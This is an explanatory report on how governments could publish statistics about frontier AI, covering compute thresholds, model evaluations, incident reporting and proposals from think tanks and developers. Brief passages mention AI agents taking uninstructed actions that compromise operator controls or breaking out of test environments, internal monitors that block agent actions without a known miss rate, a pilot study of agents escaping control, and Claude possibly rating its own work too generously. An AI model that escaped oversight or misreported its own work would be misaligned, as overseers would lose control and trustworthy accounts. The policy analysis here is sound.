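# Government Statistics on Frontier AI: How They Could Be Published and Whether They Reach Beyond Experts

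## What public statistics on frontier AI are and who publishes them now

Public statistics on frontier AI are published figures about the most capable AI systems: how much computing power goes into them, what they can do, and how often something goes wrong. Governments have published regular figures on prices, jobs and road deaths for generations, but they publish very little similar data about AI. Two government testing bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and a centre in the US Commerce Department (CAISI, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025 and renamed CAISSI in 2026), publish results on individual models. Expert panels write yearly reports, and non-profits and a university keep databases. Some of this work is careful, but none of it is published under the rules that govern inflation figures. The dispute over whether governments should do more is partly about what those rules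 would add.

### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so models soon drop out of the category. GPT-5 was at the frontier when OpenAI released it in August 2025. By the following April, CAISI was using it to show how far a Chinese model was behind the frontier. Lawmakers need a more precise test than "most capable", so many laws use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). California's frontier AI law sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that threshold.

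A capability evaluation measures what a model can do on a defined set of tasks under stated conditions. One example is "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), and nobody was defending the network.

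An incident is, loosely, an event in which an AI system causes harm or comes close to it. Frontier AI laws require developers to report serious events called critical safety incidents, but each law defines them differently. Voluntary guidance uses yet other definitions. The Vanguard USA reported in *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* that three US agencies wrote guidance in October 2026 around the "SI control incident", in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) An agent that breaks out of its test environment unprompted would count, but the same breakout would not count if a criminal had directed it.

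Once a law requires companies to file such reports, they become administrative data, which a government holds because a law or procedure requires someone to report it, as with tax returns. Official statistics, such as the monthly unemployment rate, are figures that a public body produces regularly for everyone's use, under published rules on method, timing and independence. Official statistics can be compiled from administrative data, as counts of road deaths are from police crash reports, but someone still has to decide what to count, add it up the same way each time and publish the total.

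### An evaluation, a series and an official statistic

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) provides government figures with error bars, but it is a one-off. CAISI tested a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, covering cyber security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To put models on one scale, it used item response theory, a technique also used to mark school exams. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The probability gets closer to 1 as the model's ability increases relative to the task's difficulty.

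CAISI fitted this to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, weighting the five domains equally. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 points, plus or minus 28, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, which means GPT-5.5 has more than ten times the odds of solving a given task. CAISI estimated that V4 was about eight months behind the frontier. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 matched American models that were only about two months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, which guards against picking flattering ones.

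This evaluation has no successor that measures the same thing. A series repeats a measurement at intervals so that people can compare the readings. CAISI's next assessments followed the release of other Chinese models. NIST (2026) published one of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 came six days later. The Kimi assessment covered only cyber capabilities, and the model's overall score rested on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Both contain a chart of capability over time, which is the beginning of a series. But anyone comparing the headline findings from May and July would be comparing results across five subjects with results from one.

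Estimates from different governments have the same problem. CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 is eight months behind covers all five domains. On cyber tasks alone, the AI Security Institute found that V4 and GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Both findings can be right, but a minister who asks how far the best open Chinese models trail the leaders will get two official-looking answers, because there is no standard definition of "behind."

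Monthly inflation shows what statistical rules involve. In the United States the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the consumer price index, and four features set it apart from a good one-off study:

- The definition is fixed. The index tracks the average change in what urban consumers pay for a basket of goods and services, and the Bureau updates the weights in the basket on an announced cycle.
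- There is a release calendar. The Bureau announces the dates well ahead, so it cannot hold back a bad month or hurry out a good one without everyone noticing.
- The methods are public, in a handbook that covers how the Bureau samples shops, collects prices and deals with products that disappear.
- Revisions follow a rule. The unadjusted index normally stands as first published. Once a year the Bureau recalculates its seasonal adjustments and revises up to five years of the adjusted figures.

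The calendar also makes missed releases visible. When a government shutdown stopped price collection in October 2025, the Bureau published no headline index for that month, leaving a visible gap in the series. AI evaluations have no such calendar, so outsiders cannot tell which releases are missing. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, yet NIST lists assessments of three Chinese models from July or later. Revisions are also hard to trace. NIST's page on Kimi K3 has a release date of 23 July and an update date of 12 August, with no explanation of what changed.

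Several useful series are published without statistical rules. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human needs. METR publishes its method and adds new models to the same chart, but it can change the method or stop at any time, and it is not obliged to publish on a given day.

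### Two expert reports for governments

The International AI Safety Report and the UN's scientific panel on AI are the nearest thing to an agreed international account of frontier AI. Both collect and assess other people's evidence rather than produce statistics of their own.

The Safety Report grew out of the AI summit that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The first edition appeared in January 2025 and the second on 3 February 2026. According to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report (2026), more than 100 independent experts wrote it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and from bodies including the EU, the OECD and the UN. The British government commissioned the report, and the report's secretariat is within AISI.

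The newer UN panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published its first report on 1 July 2026, days before a meeting of governments in Geneva. The *Preliminary Report* covers seven domains, from the science of AI to human rights and the economy. The next annual report is due for a second meeting in New York in May 2027. The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms independently of any government, institution or company, as The Standard noted in *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Bengio helps lead both efforts, co-chairing the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa.

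According to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), Ressa told reporters that the panel included only findings with broad scientific consensus. This requirement makes the findings hard to dismiss but slow to appear, and Ressa said that evidence often reaches policymakers too late. The panel plans shorter briefs on fast-moving issues, which may reduce the delay.

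Neither report can include data that nobody has collected. The Safety Report acknowledges that systematic data on how common and how severe AI harms are remain limited for the vast majority of risks, according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026). The report's announcement lists a rise in deepfake incidents among its highlights, but the only figure it gives there is that 19 out of 20 popular "nudify" apps specialise in the simulated undressing of women. That figure describes what the apps are for, so it doesn't show whether incidents rose or by how much.

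The figures on use have a similar problem. In February the Safety Report estimated that "leading AI systems" had at least 700 million weekly users, and in July the UN panel estimated that "conversational AI" had over a billion. The difference may be because 300 million people took up AI in five months, or because the second category is wider. A statistical office would have to settle on one definition before publishing the second figure.

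### Who publishes what in late 2026

California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports from developers under the state's frontier AI law and must produce anonymised summaries of them every year from 2027. Under the EU's AI Act, developers must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model passes 10^25 FLOP of training compute, and must report serious incidents with models in the Act's highest-risk class. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, tracks AI incidents reported in the news. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, estimates training compute from public information and combines benchmark results into a capability index. Stanford University's AI Index compiles figures on research, investment, model performance and policy.

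| Publisher | Public or private | What it measures | How often | Under statistical rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Public (UK) | Capabilities and safeguards of frontier models | Irregular; first Trends Report in December 2025 | No |
| CAISI | Public (US) | Capabilities and security of US and foreign models | Irregular, model by model | No |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Public (state) | Critical safety incidents that developers report | Yearly summary, from 2027 | No; a duty under the incident law |
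| European Commission | Public (EU) | Models above a compute threshold; serious incidents | Notifications as they arrive; no regular statistical release | No |
| OECD | Public (intergovernmental) | AI incidents and hazards in the news | Continuous | No |
| International AI Safety Report | Public commission, independent authors | Nothing directly; reviews evidence on capabilities and risks | Yearly so far | No |
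| UN scientific panel on AI | Public (UN), independent members | Nothing directly; reviews evidence in seven domains | Yearly; first report July 2026 | No |
| Epoch AI | Private non-profit | Training compute, data centres, capabilities | Continuous | No |
| METR | Private non-profit | Time horizons | As it tests new models | No |
| Stanford's AI Index | Private university | Compiled figures on research, investment and performance | Yearly | No |

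The last column has the same entry in every row. Some of these publishers have good methods and some publish regularly, but none works under a statistical code that would require both.

Governments are strongest on capability statistics because they have access that outsiders lack. The AI Security Institute, which has an annual budget of £66 million, tests leading models before release. Its Trends Report drew on two years of this testing, but the *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) gives no date for another. Outsiders are stronger on training compute. Epoch AI, a non-profit independent of the AI companies, publishes running estimates, and Stanford has drawn on its data. The OECD counts incidents reported in the news, while the reports that developers must file go to regulators. Companies publish test results for their own models, but the DeepSeek case is a reason not to take those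 results at face value.

Statistical offices already produce official figures on AI, but these cover its use by businesses rather than frontier AI development. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks businesses every year whether they use AI, and the US Census Bureau runs a survey with a similar question. Standard survey methods work for this because there are many thousands of firms and each can answer a simple question. Frontier AI, by contrast, has only a handful of developers, and they hold most of the numbers themselves.

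The American government keeps adding methods that a future statistical series could use, though none of the three described here is itself a series. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a NIST programme that will grade models on exclusive data. *GAO Unveils Framework to Assess AI Competitiveness* (Edwards, 2026) sets out the Government Accountability Office's four-step procedure, in which analysts choose indicators to compare countries. NIST also opened its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment on 24 November.

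People who agree that the present supply is patchy still disagree about the remedy. Some want a neutral public body to publish regular figures. Others would leave the job to independent publishers, keep sensitive results confidential, or spend the money elsewhere. Which of them is right depends on five questions:

- Can a public body count computing power when the companies hold the records?
- Can it measure capability in the same way for years, when the models and the tests both change within months?
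- Can it count incidents while the definitions differ and those who must report have reasons to stay quiet?
- Can it stay independent of the government that funds it and of the companies whose cooperation it needs?
- Would the figures reach policymakers, firms and the public, and would anybody decide differently because of them?

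## The case for regular statistics from a neutral public body

Governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but they mostly learn about AI by convening experts. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) called this "too ad-hoc and slow" and proposed that governments measure AI continuously themselves. Jess Whittlestone was a researcher at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, who had co-written Stanford's AI Index, worked at Anthropic, a frontier developer. Later advocates also compared AI monitoring to economic statistics but wanted far more of the companies' own data.

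### What governments would measure

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to continuously test AI systems already on the market for bias, reliability and potential for misuse. Their example was facial recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades research project found that products from several companies performed inconsistently across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response. A year later NIST tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant gaps between demographic groups.

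They also wanted governments to follow research through published papers, benchmark scores and the computing power used for each result. Tracking computing power can give an earlier warning than test scores, because a developer has to use that power before there is a model to test.

Governments would set the aims and keep the datasets and core tools, while universities and contractors did some of the work. Whittlestone and Clark thought this would give civil servants technical skills and make governments less dependent on outside suppliers. They worried that a measurement body could end up with no connection to decision-makers, so they wanted its first projects to answer questions that policymakers already had.

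Whittlestone and Clark's proposal differs somewhat from a neutral statistical office. They wanted measurers and policymakers to work closely together, whereas the codes that govern official statistics limit ministers' influence over the figures. They also wanted governments to use the figures to bring about change, for example by ranking systems on fairness so that companies would compete to improve. Companies near the bottom of an official ranking may not regard its publisher as neutral.

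### What they predicted, and what happened

Whittlestone and Clark predicted three consequences if governments did not start measuring AI. First, companies would exploit the lack of measurement to release harmful technology. Second, governments would fall further behind companies in what they knew, and unwelcome surprises would lead to hurried, uninformed laws. Third, private funders would pay for measurement that served commercial interests.

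Five years later, the evidence for the growing gap in knowledge is strong in one area, training compute. In 2021 an analyst could estimate how much compute a model was trained with by reading the developer's paper, as Whittlestone and Clark suggested. In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 with a technical report that left out the model's size, hardware, training compute and dataset. *Keeping an eye on AI* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023) notes that OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons.

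The British and American safety institutes reached voluntary agreements with leading developers to test models before release. These agreements give governments more access than Whittlestone and Clark had asked for. They expected governments to see only what an ordinary customer could see.

Hurried lawmaking is harder to find, at least on AI and jobs, where members of Congress responded with at least five bills to collect data. Private publishers did fill the gap, but the main ones are non-profits and a university, which doesn't fit the prediction about commercial interests very well. The State of AI Report, a yearly review written by venture capital investors, is an exception.

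The prediction about harmful technology is almost impossible to check because nobody has systematic data on AI harms. All three predictions also described what would happen if governments did nothing. Britain and the United States set up testing institutes, so events since 2021 are not a clean test of the predictions.

### From public sources to company records

By 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute had concluded that governments could not rely on what companies chose to publish. It recommended that the British government require standard disclosures where voluntary ones fell short. The government could then collect information about:

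- inputs such as data and computing power
- the model itself, including its size and developer
- how the developer tested it
- its users, revenue and recorded accidents
- side effects, such as its environmental footprint.

Some of this information already exists in government files. The institute suggested estimating computing power partly from financial reports, import duties and export controls. It also proposed a national record of AI harms and notice from developers before they begin large training runs.

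The Ada Lovelace Institute compared statistics on AI to inflation statistics, which turn thousands of prices into one figure that the public and the central bank can both use. It quoted Alexandre Lamfalussy, who led the forerunner of the European Central Bank: "Nothing is more important for monetary policy than good statistics." He reasoned that a central bank has to explain its decisions to be credible, and it needs figures to do that.

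The comparison with a price index is weaker on method. A price index combines thousands of prices, so a mistake in one hardly matters and the published figure doesn't reveal any shop's confidential data. There are so few frontier developers, however, that a mistake in one developer's return could noticeably change an AI figure.

The institute's other comparison, with COVID-19 dashboards, is closer. Governments built those dashboards quickly from laboratory and hospital reports and published them despite known gaps. Case counts also rose when more people took tests, and an AI incident count would have the same problem if companies looked harder for incidents.

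Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, turned to what happens after release. Tests before release cannot fully predict a model's effects, because these depend on who uses it and for what. The paper lists figures that governments could request from companies, along with the drawbacks of each. A few examples:

| Figure | What it would help with | Drawback |
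|---|---|---|
| Total use of a model | Measuring how fast AI use is growing | Coarse; a survey may do as well |
| Use by industry | Spotting over-reliance in critical sectors | Could reveal market gaps to competitors |
| Use of tools such as web browsers | Judging how far AI can act on its own | May reveal proprietary information |
| Refused requests and closed accounts | Measuring misuse and how well safeguards work | Rewards companies for detecting less misuse |
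| Incidents | Preventing repeat failures | Costly to report and hard to define |

Misuse figures can mislead because a company that searches hard for misuse will report more of it than a careless one. If the press treats a high number as a sign of danger, publishing the figures will hurt the companies that do the most to find problems.

Stein and colleagues thought governments could start with voluntary requests but warned that the companies that agree may not be typical. Mandatory reporting avoids this problem, and the EU's AI Act already requires some monitoring after release. Neither approach would fully measure the use of models whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anyone can run such a model on their own hardware, so no single company can report how much people use it.

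### Counting AI use in the economy

The most detailed American proposal, Brookings' *Counting AI*, is for statistics on who uses AI. It starts from existing surveys, whose results depend heavily on definitions. In 2018 a Census Bureau survey found that fewer than 6% of firms regularly used AI, but weighting the firms by employment raised the figure to 18%. In December 2025 another Census survey found that about 18% of firms had used AI in the past two weeks. A careless reader could compare this with the first 2018 figure and conclude that AI use had tripled, or with the second and conclude that it hadn't changed.

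Surveys like these show whether firms use AI but not how heavily. Brookings therefore proposes a Generative AI Intensity Index, an idea from the policy group SeedAI. AI providers already meter the tokens their models process. They would convert this usage, including image generation, into a common unit called the Normalized Token Equivalent, group it by industry and region, remove anything that identifies customers, and pass the totals to the government. NIST would set the technical standards, and an interagency task force would govern the index.

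The index would be quick to produce and would spare businesses another questionnaire, but it would count tokens, and a model that reasons at length before it answers uses more of them for the same job. The index could therefore rise without AI doing any more work. The figures would also come from the companies that sell AI, so someone would have to audit them.

Congress is considering simpler measures. The U.S. House's *AI Workforce Assessment and Research Enhancement Act* (2026), or AWARE Act, would add AI use to the statistics the Bureau of Labor Statistics must collect. The Bureau would have to start within 18 months of the bill becoming law. According to the CHRO Association's *Newly introduced bill would expand data collection on AI job impacts*, a House committee approved the bill by 19 votes to 14 on 25 June 2026, with only one Democrat in favour.

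The AI DATA Act would put questions on AI in a Census business survey every quarter for ten years, according to Sen. Mark Kelly's office (*Kelly, Banks, Young Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track, Inform AI’s Impact*).

Other bills differ over whether companies should have to report. One would require major employers to report AI-related layoffs every quarter, according to Maruccia's *A new bipartisan bill would force companies to reveal how AI is*. The Workforce Transparency Act would let companies decide whether to submit data and forbid agencies to hold a refusal against them. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support it, according to FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts*. Their support may bring in data quickly, but companies would still choose what to share.

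All these bills concern work. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act comes closest to covering frontier AI, because it would require the Labor Department to develop benchmarks for which tasks AI may automate, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). None of the bills deals with training compute or safety incidents.

Politicians in both parties want official figures. In March 2026, nine senators urged the statistical agencies to become an "agile, objective, and reliable source" on AI and jobs, according to the Hampton Roads Messenger's *Bipartisan Senators Push for Federal Data on AI*. The senators acknowledged in their announcement that federal data lagged behind private data.

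### The argument in five steps

Together, these proposals support an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. AI companies hold most of the important data.
2. They publish it selectively.
3. Measurement is a public good, so the market will supply too little of it.
4. A shared set of facts narrows disputes.
5. A series that begins early provides a baseline for judging later change.

The claims about what companies hold and publish are empirical, and there is good evidence for them, including OpenAI's silence about GPT-4 and DeepSeek's choice of flattering tests. Selective publication need not be dishonest. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepted that companies have good reasons to keep some details from competitors and criminals. Regulators will be able to check the claims better once reports are mandatory, by comparing the reports with what companies and outside researchers published.

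These two claims justify only collecting data, since a government could gather everything on the list without publishing it. The Ada Lovelace Institute itself described publishing computing data as a possibility, so the case for public statistics needs the other steps.

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to withhold from people who don't pay. Published statistics fit this definition well. Whether the market supplies too few of them is an empirical question. The Ada Lovelace Institute pointed to small publishers that might not continue and to an incident database that relied on volunteers. But even if the supply is too small, a government could pay a university or non-profit to produce the statistics, so the public-good argument supports public funding more clearly than it supports a public body.

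The claim that shared facts narrow disputes has the least evidence. Brookings hopes for "a shared empirical baseline" like those for emissions and GDP, but people still argue bitterly about both.

An official figure could settle only part of the debate about AI and jobs. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said that more than a hundred thousand Americans had already lost their jobs in AI-driven layoffs, according to the Hampton Roads Messenger's *Warner, Budd Introduce Bill to Study AI Impact, Guide Lawmakers*. At a Senate hearing in July 2026, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank, testified that early evidence did not yet show broad AI-driven job losses. Both could be right, since a hundred thousand jobs is a small share of American employment. An official count might settle how many people AI has put out of work if employers were honest about their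 reasons for layoffs, but people would still disagree about what counts as broad.

Part of the case for collecting a baseline now is that nobody can go back and survey firms in 2021. The two Census results show the problems that arise without a consistent series. But an early start helps only if the measure stays useful. In 2021 Whittlestone and Clark suggested tracking progress with ImageNet, a test of image recognition, and SuperGLUE, a test of language skills. A government that had taken their advice would now have a five-year series from which it could learn little about whether a model can attack a company network. Training compute would have been a better choice, although the papers they planned to take the figures from no longer report them.

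### Where the statistics could come from

Four kinds of organisation could do the job. The table gives a rough judgement of each.

| Possible home | Legal power to collect data | Technical skill | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National statistics office | Strong where the law allows compulsory surveys | Strong on surveys, weak on testing models | Strongest, because of statistical codes | Regular once running, slow to start |
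| Safety institute | Weak; relies on developers' agreement | Strongest on frontier models | Depends on its legal status | Fast |
| Regulator or emergency office | Strong within its own law | Uneven | Has enforcement or political duties besides statistics | Reports can arrive fast; publication may be slow |
| International body | Little; relies on member governments | Can draw on members' experts | Not under one government, but members must agree | Usually slow |

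A 2017 law lets Britain's Office for National Statistics compel businesses to answer surveys, and Stein and colleagues offer it as a model. Statistical offices have little experience with frontier models, though the PREPARE Act would let the Labor Department hire AI experts. Delay is a bigger problem for statistics on frontier AI than for those on employment. GPT-5 fell behind the frontier within about eight months, and the AWARE Act allows more than twice that long before data collection must begin.

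The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), written with people from industry, universities and civil society, argues for making AISI an independent body with a legal basis and the ability to share relevant information with the public. It opposes making AISI a regulator because developers might stop trusting it. As a warning, it cites the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, whose work suffered because the government never made it independent as promised. The plan's weakness is that a developer could still refuse to cooperate.

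Regulators can demand answers, but companies that fear a penalty have a reason to under-report. Limited funding also constrains regulators. According to the Tony Blair Institute, the British government had in 2024 allocated £10 million to help existing regulators deal with AI, compared with £400 million for AISI until the end of the decade. An emergency office, such as the one that receives incident reports in California, can be well suited to handling urgent calls but not necessarily to compiling a consistent series of statistics.

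An international body could make countries' figures comparable, as the International Labour Organization does for workplace injuries by combining national statistics. This depends on national authorities collecting reports first, and few countries have a similar system for AI.

The best arrangement would probably have a regulator collect the reports, a safety institute test the models, and a statistics office control the definitions and the release date. This resembles both the mixed model that Whittlestone and Clark preferred and Brookings' task force. The agencies would need a law allowing them to share confidential data, and one of them would have to be accountable for late or faulty figures.

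### A sample quarterly release

The release below is only an illustration, and every number in it is invented. It assumes that the three agencies divide the work in this way. The front page would give three figures:

- Developers released seven models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (range: six to eight). One developer filed late, so the statisticians estimated its figures from public information.
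- The most capable model scored 1,310 points on a fixed set of tasks (95% interval: 1,270 to 1,350).
- Developers reported 14 critical safety incidents (range: 14 to 17). Investigators have yet to classify three further reports, and the range does not include incidents that nobody reported.

A note on method would define a critical safety incident, list the subjects tested and state how many tokens each model could use. It would also explain why the release leaves out the total computing power. With so few developers, one company could subtract its own figure from the total and estimate its rivals'. The note would end with the date of the next release.

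The last page would correct the previous quarter's figures:

| Previous quarter | First published | Revised | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models above 10^26 FLOP | 5 | 6 | A developer filed late |
| Highest capability score | 1,240 ± 40 | 1,225 ± 40 | Testers removed three faulty tasks |
| Critical safety incidents | 11 | 13 | Investigators confirmed two reports |

The capability score rose by 85 points from the revised figure, or 70 from the figure first published. If the errors in the two quarters are independent, the margin of error on the difference is √(40² + 40²), or about 57 points, so the 85-point rise is probably real.

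The increase from 13 incidents to 14 is almost no evidence that the underlying rate has risen. If incidents happen independently at a steady average rate of 13 a quarter, the count will typically differ from that average by about 3.6 (√13) through chance.

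## The cases for independent publishers, for confidentiality and for other priorities

A quarterly release from a public body would need new laws, new staff and agencies willing to share their data. Some people who want better information about AI would rather get it from non-profits and from the companies themselves. Others want companies to tell the government a lot and the public very little. A more basic objection is that more figures would change hardly anything because politicians already know enough to act.

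### Non-profits as publishers

Independent researchers can start counting something new within weeks, while the AWARE Act allows 18 months to begin. On 8 July 2026, Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that 21 notable organisations had disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June. This was more than 3.5 times the monthly record set before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find such flaws on its own.

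An established series of official statistics can be roughly as quick as Epoch AI was. The American consumer price index, for example, usually comes out about two weeks after the month it covers. Non-profits are faster mainly at starting new series, which matters in a field where the interesting questions keep changing.

Independent publishers are also harder to silence. A minister could order a government institute to stop publishing but has no such power over Epoch AI or METR. The reported halt to CAISI's research releases, whatever its cause, suggests that this is a practical concern.

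Both non-profits do take government money, though. Donations provide most of METR's funding, but its funders include the AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing risk. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free tokens. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, has also said that the companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained their models, so METR has to compete with those companies for staff.

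Epoch AI has closer commercial ties. Most of its funding comes from grants and donations, according to its *support us* page, but it also has contracts with large AI companies such as Google and with the British government's science and technology department. It built a mathematics benchmark in partnership with OpenAI. A statistics office would find it hard to explain why it was taking money from a company whose models it ranked, although none of these ties shows that Epoch AI has distorted a figure.

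### What companies could publish

Outsiders can't see what happens inside a company. This matters most for automated AI research, where developers use AI to build the next generation of AI. In June 2026, Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up this work and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, made detailed proposals in August. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want more openness about five things:

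- the science behind AI progress in general
- how well AI can do specific research tasks
- how far each company has automated its own research
- how each company manages the risks of automation, and what has gone wrong
- the documents that set out how a company wants its models to behave.

AI companies used to publish more of their science. In 2020 OpenAI described the design, training and data of GPT-3 in detail, and in 2022 Google published its findings on how computing power, data and design affect what a model can do. Fist and colleagues want employees to press their managers to return to this practice and industry bodies to help. They think the risk to trade secrets is manageable because the leading American and Chinese companies probably already know most of the industry-wide technical facts.

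They oppose a legal mandate for most of this information. They think Congress should require disclosure about risk management, incidents and intended model behaviour, and should protect whistleblowers. Their general tests for a good policy help explain the distinction. A policy should impose little burden even if the feared risks never appear, and it should not create a regulator that others could misuse. A duty to publish research data might fail both tests.

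OpenAI gave up the old habit of disclosure with GPT-4, partly because of competition, which hasn't eased since. *When AI Builds AI*, published in January 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described access to evidence on automated research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases". Fist and colleagues build on its findings, so they accept that voluntary publishing has worked badly so far. They are betting that pressure from staff and industry bodies can improve it.

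### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic published some of what the Institute for Progress had asked for. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a prototype called the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's research and development its model Claude does. Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal records and rated different kinds of work on a scale that Epoch AI had developed. The scale runs from AL0 to AL5, and these are the levels that matter most for reading the result:

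| Level | What AI does |
|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing |
| AL3 ("collaborates") | Large parts of a task, under close human direction |
| AL4 ("leads") | Most of a task from a general instruction, while a human supervises |
| AL5 | The whole task, with no human involved |

Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. More than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or above, and none had reached AL5.

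The jump is striking, but an index that counts only work above a threshold can exaggerate a change. If Claude needed slightly too much help in February to qualify as leading many tasks, a modest improvement would move a large share of the work over the threshold at once.

Anthropic also acknowledged that its own models made the ratings. Claude may rate itself too generously, and outsiders can't repeat the exercise without the records. Some alternatives depend less on judgement. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking, among other things, the capital share of research spending (roughly, the share spent on computers rather than people) and how researchers divide their time. An auditor could check the capital share against a company's accounts.

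Anthropic also published figures on oversight and computing power. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working on its busiest internal research platform at a time. An automated monitor checked every action before it happened. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 20,000. Nobody can tell whether that is reassuring without an estimate of how many harmful actions the monitor missed. Safety work received about 6% of research computing power during one sample week in July. Anthropic cautioned that computing power is an imperfect guide to how much a company cares about safety, and a single week is weak evidence for any conclusion.

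### An outside check, with redactions

Anthropic plans to publish these measurements regularly and to let outside evaluators monitor them. A separate METR project gives an idea of how well outside monitoring could work. METR spent 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

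METR's access affected its conclusions. Anthropic's staff had guessed in informal polls that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered casually and faster individuals don't speed up a whole company by the same amount. Anthropic's published estimate of the overall speedup was 1.7 times, and METR's was higher because it included unreleased models. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration.

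Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress. A government planning for the next year would particularly want that analysis. METR conceded that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

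Supporters of a public body can reply that METR had access at Anthropic's invitation, which Anthropic doesn't have to renew. METR also can't demand the same data from OpenAI or Google, so it can't produce an industry total. A public body with legal powers could demand the data and produce the total, although companies would surely ask it for the same redactions.

That reply would be much weaker if several developers opened their records to the same evaluators every year, used the same definitions and accepted unwelcome results. In a partial precedent, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot study of the risk that AI agents escape control inside the companies, according to METR's *Why donate* page. If companies instead drop a series when its results become embarrassing, or redact more each time, the case for relying on them and the evaluators they invite will look much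 worse.

### Telling the government in confidence

Anthropic made redactions because the evidence was to be published. A company might have let officials read the same evidence in full if nobody had planned to publish it. In 2023 Mulani and Whittlestone suggested a voluntary scheme of this kind in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published the proposal as their own view. At the time, the public sources that Whittlestone had relied on two years earlier were becoming scarcer, and company leaders were offering to tell governments more. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted the government to have "much more insight into what companies like ours are doing".

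Under the scheme, developers of the most powerful models would send the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence a "training run report". They would file a first version before training began, update it during training, and add to it before and after release. Ideally the office would hear at least a month before training and a month before release. Each report would contain two kinds of information:

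- the results of the company's tests, including tests for dangerous abilities such as cyber attacks and weapon design
- the computing power and training time, the number and type of chips, and where the chips were and who supplied them.

A manager and two technical experts would run the pilot. Only a few trusted officials would see the full reports. Security advisers, regulators and standards bodies would receive recommendations based on them, and outside academics could comment on the recommendations. The plan includes no figures for the public.

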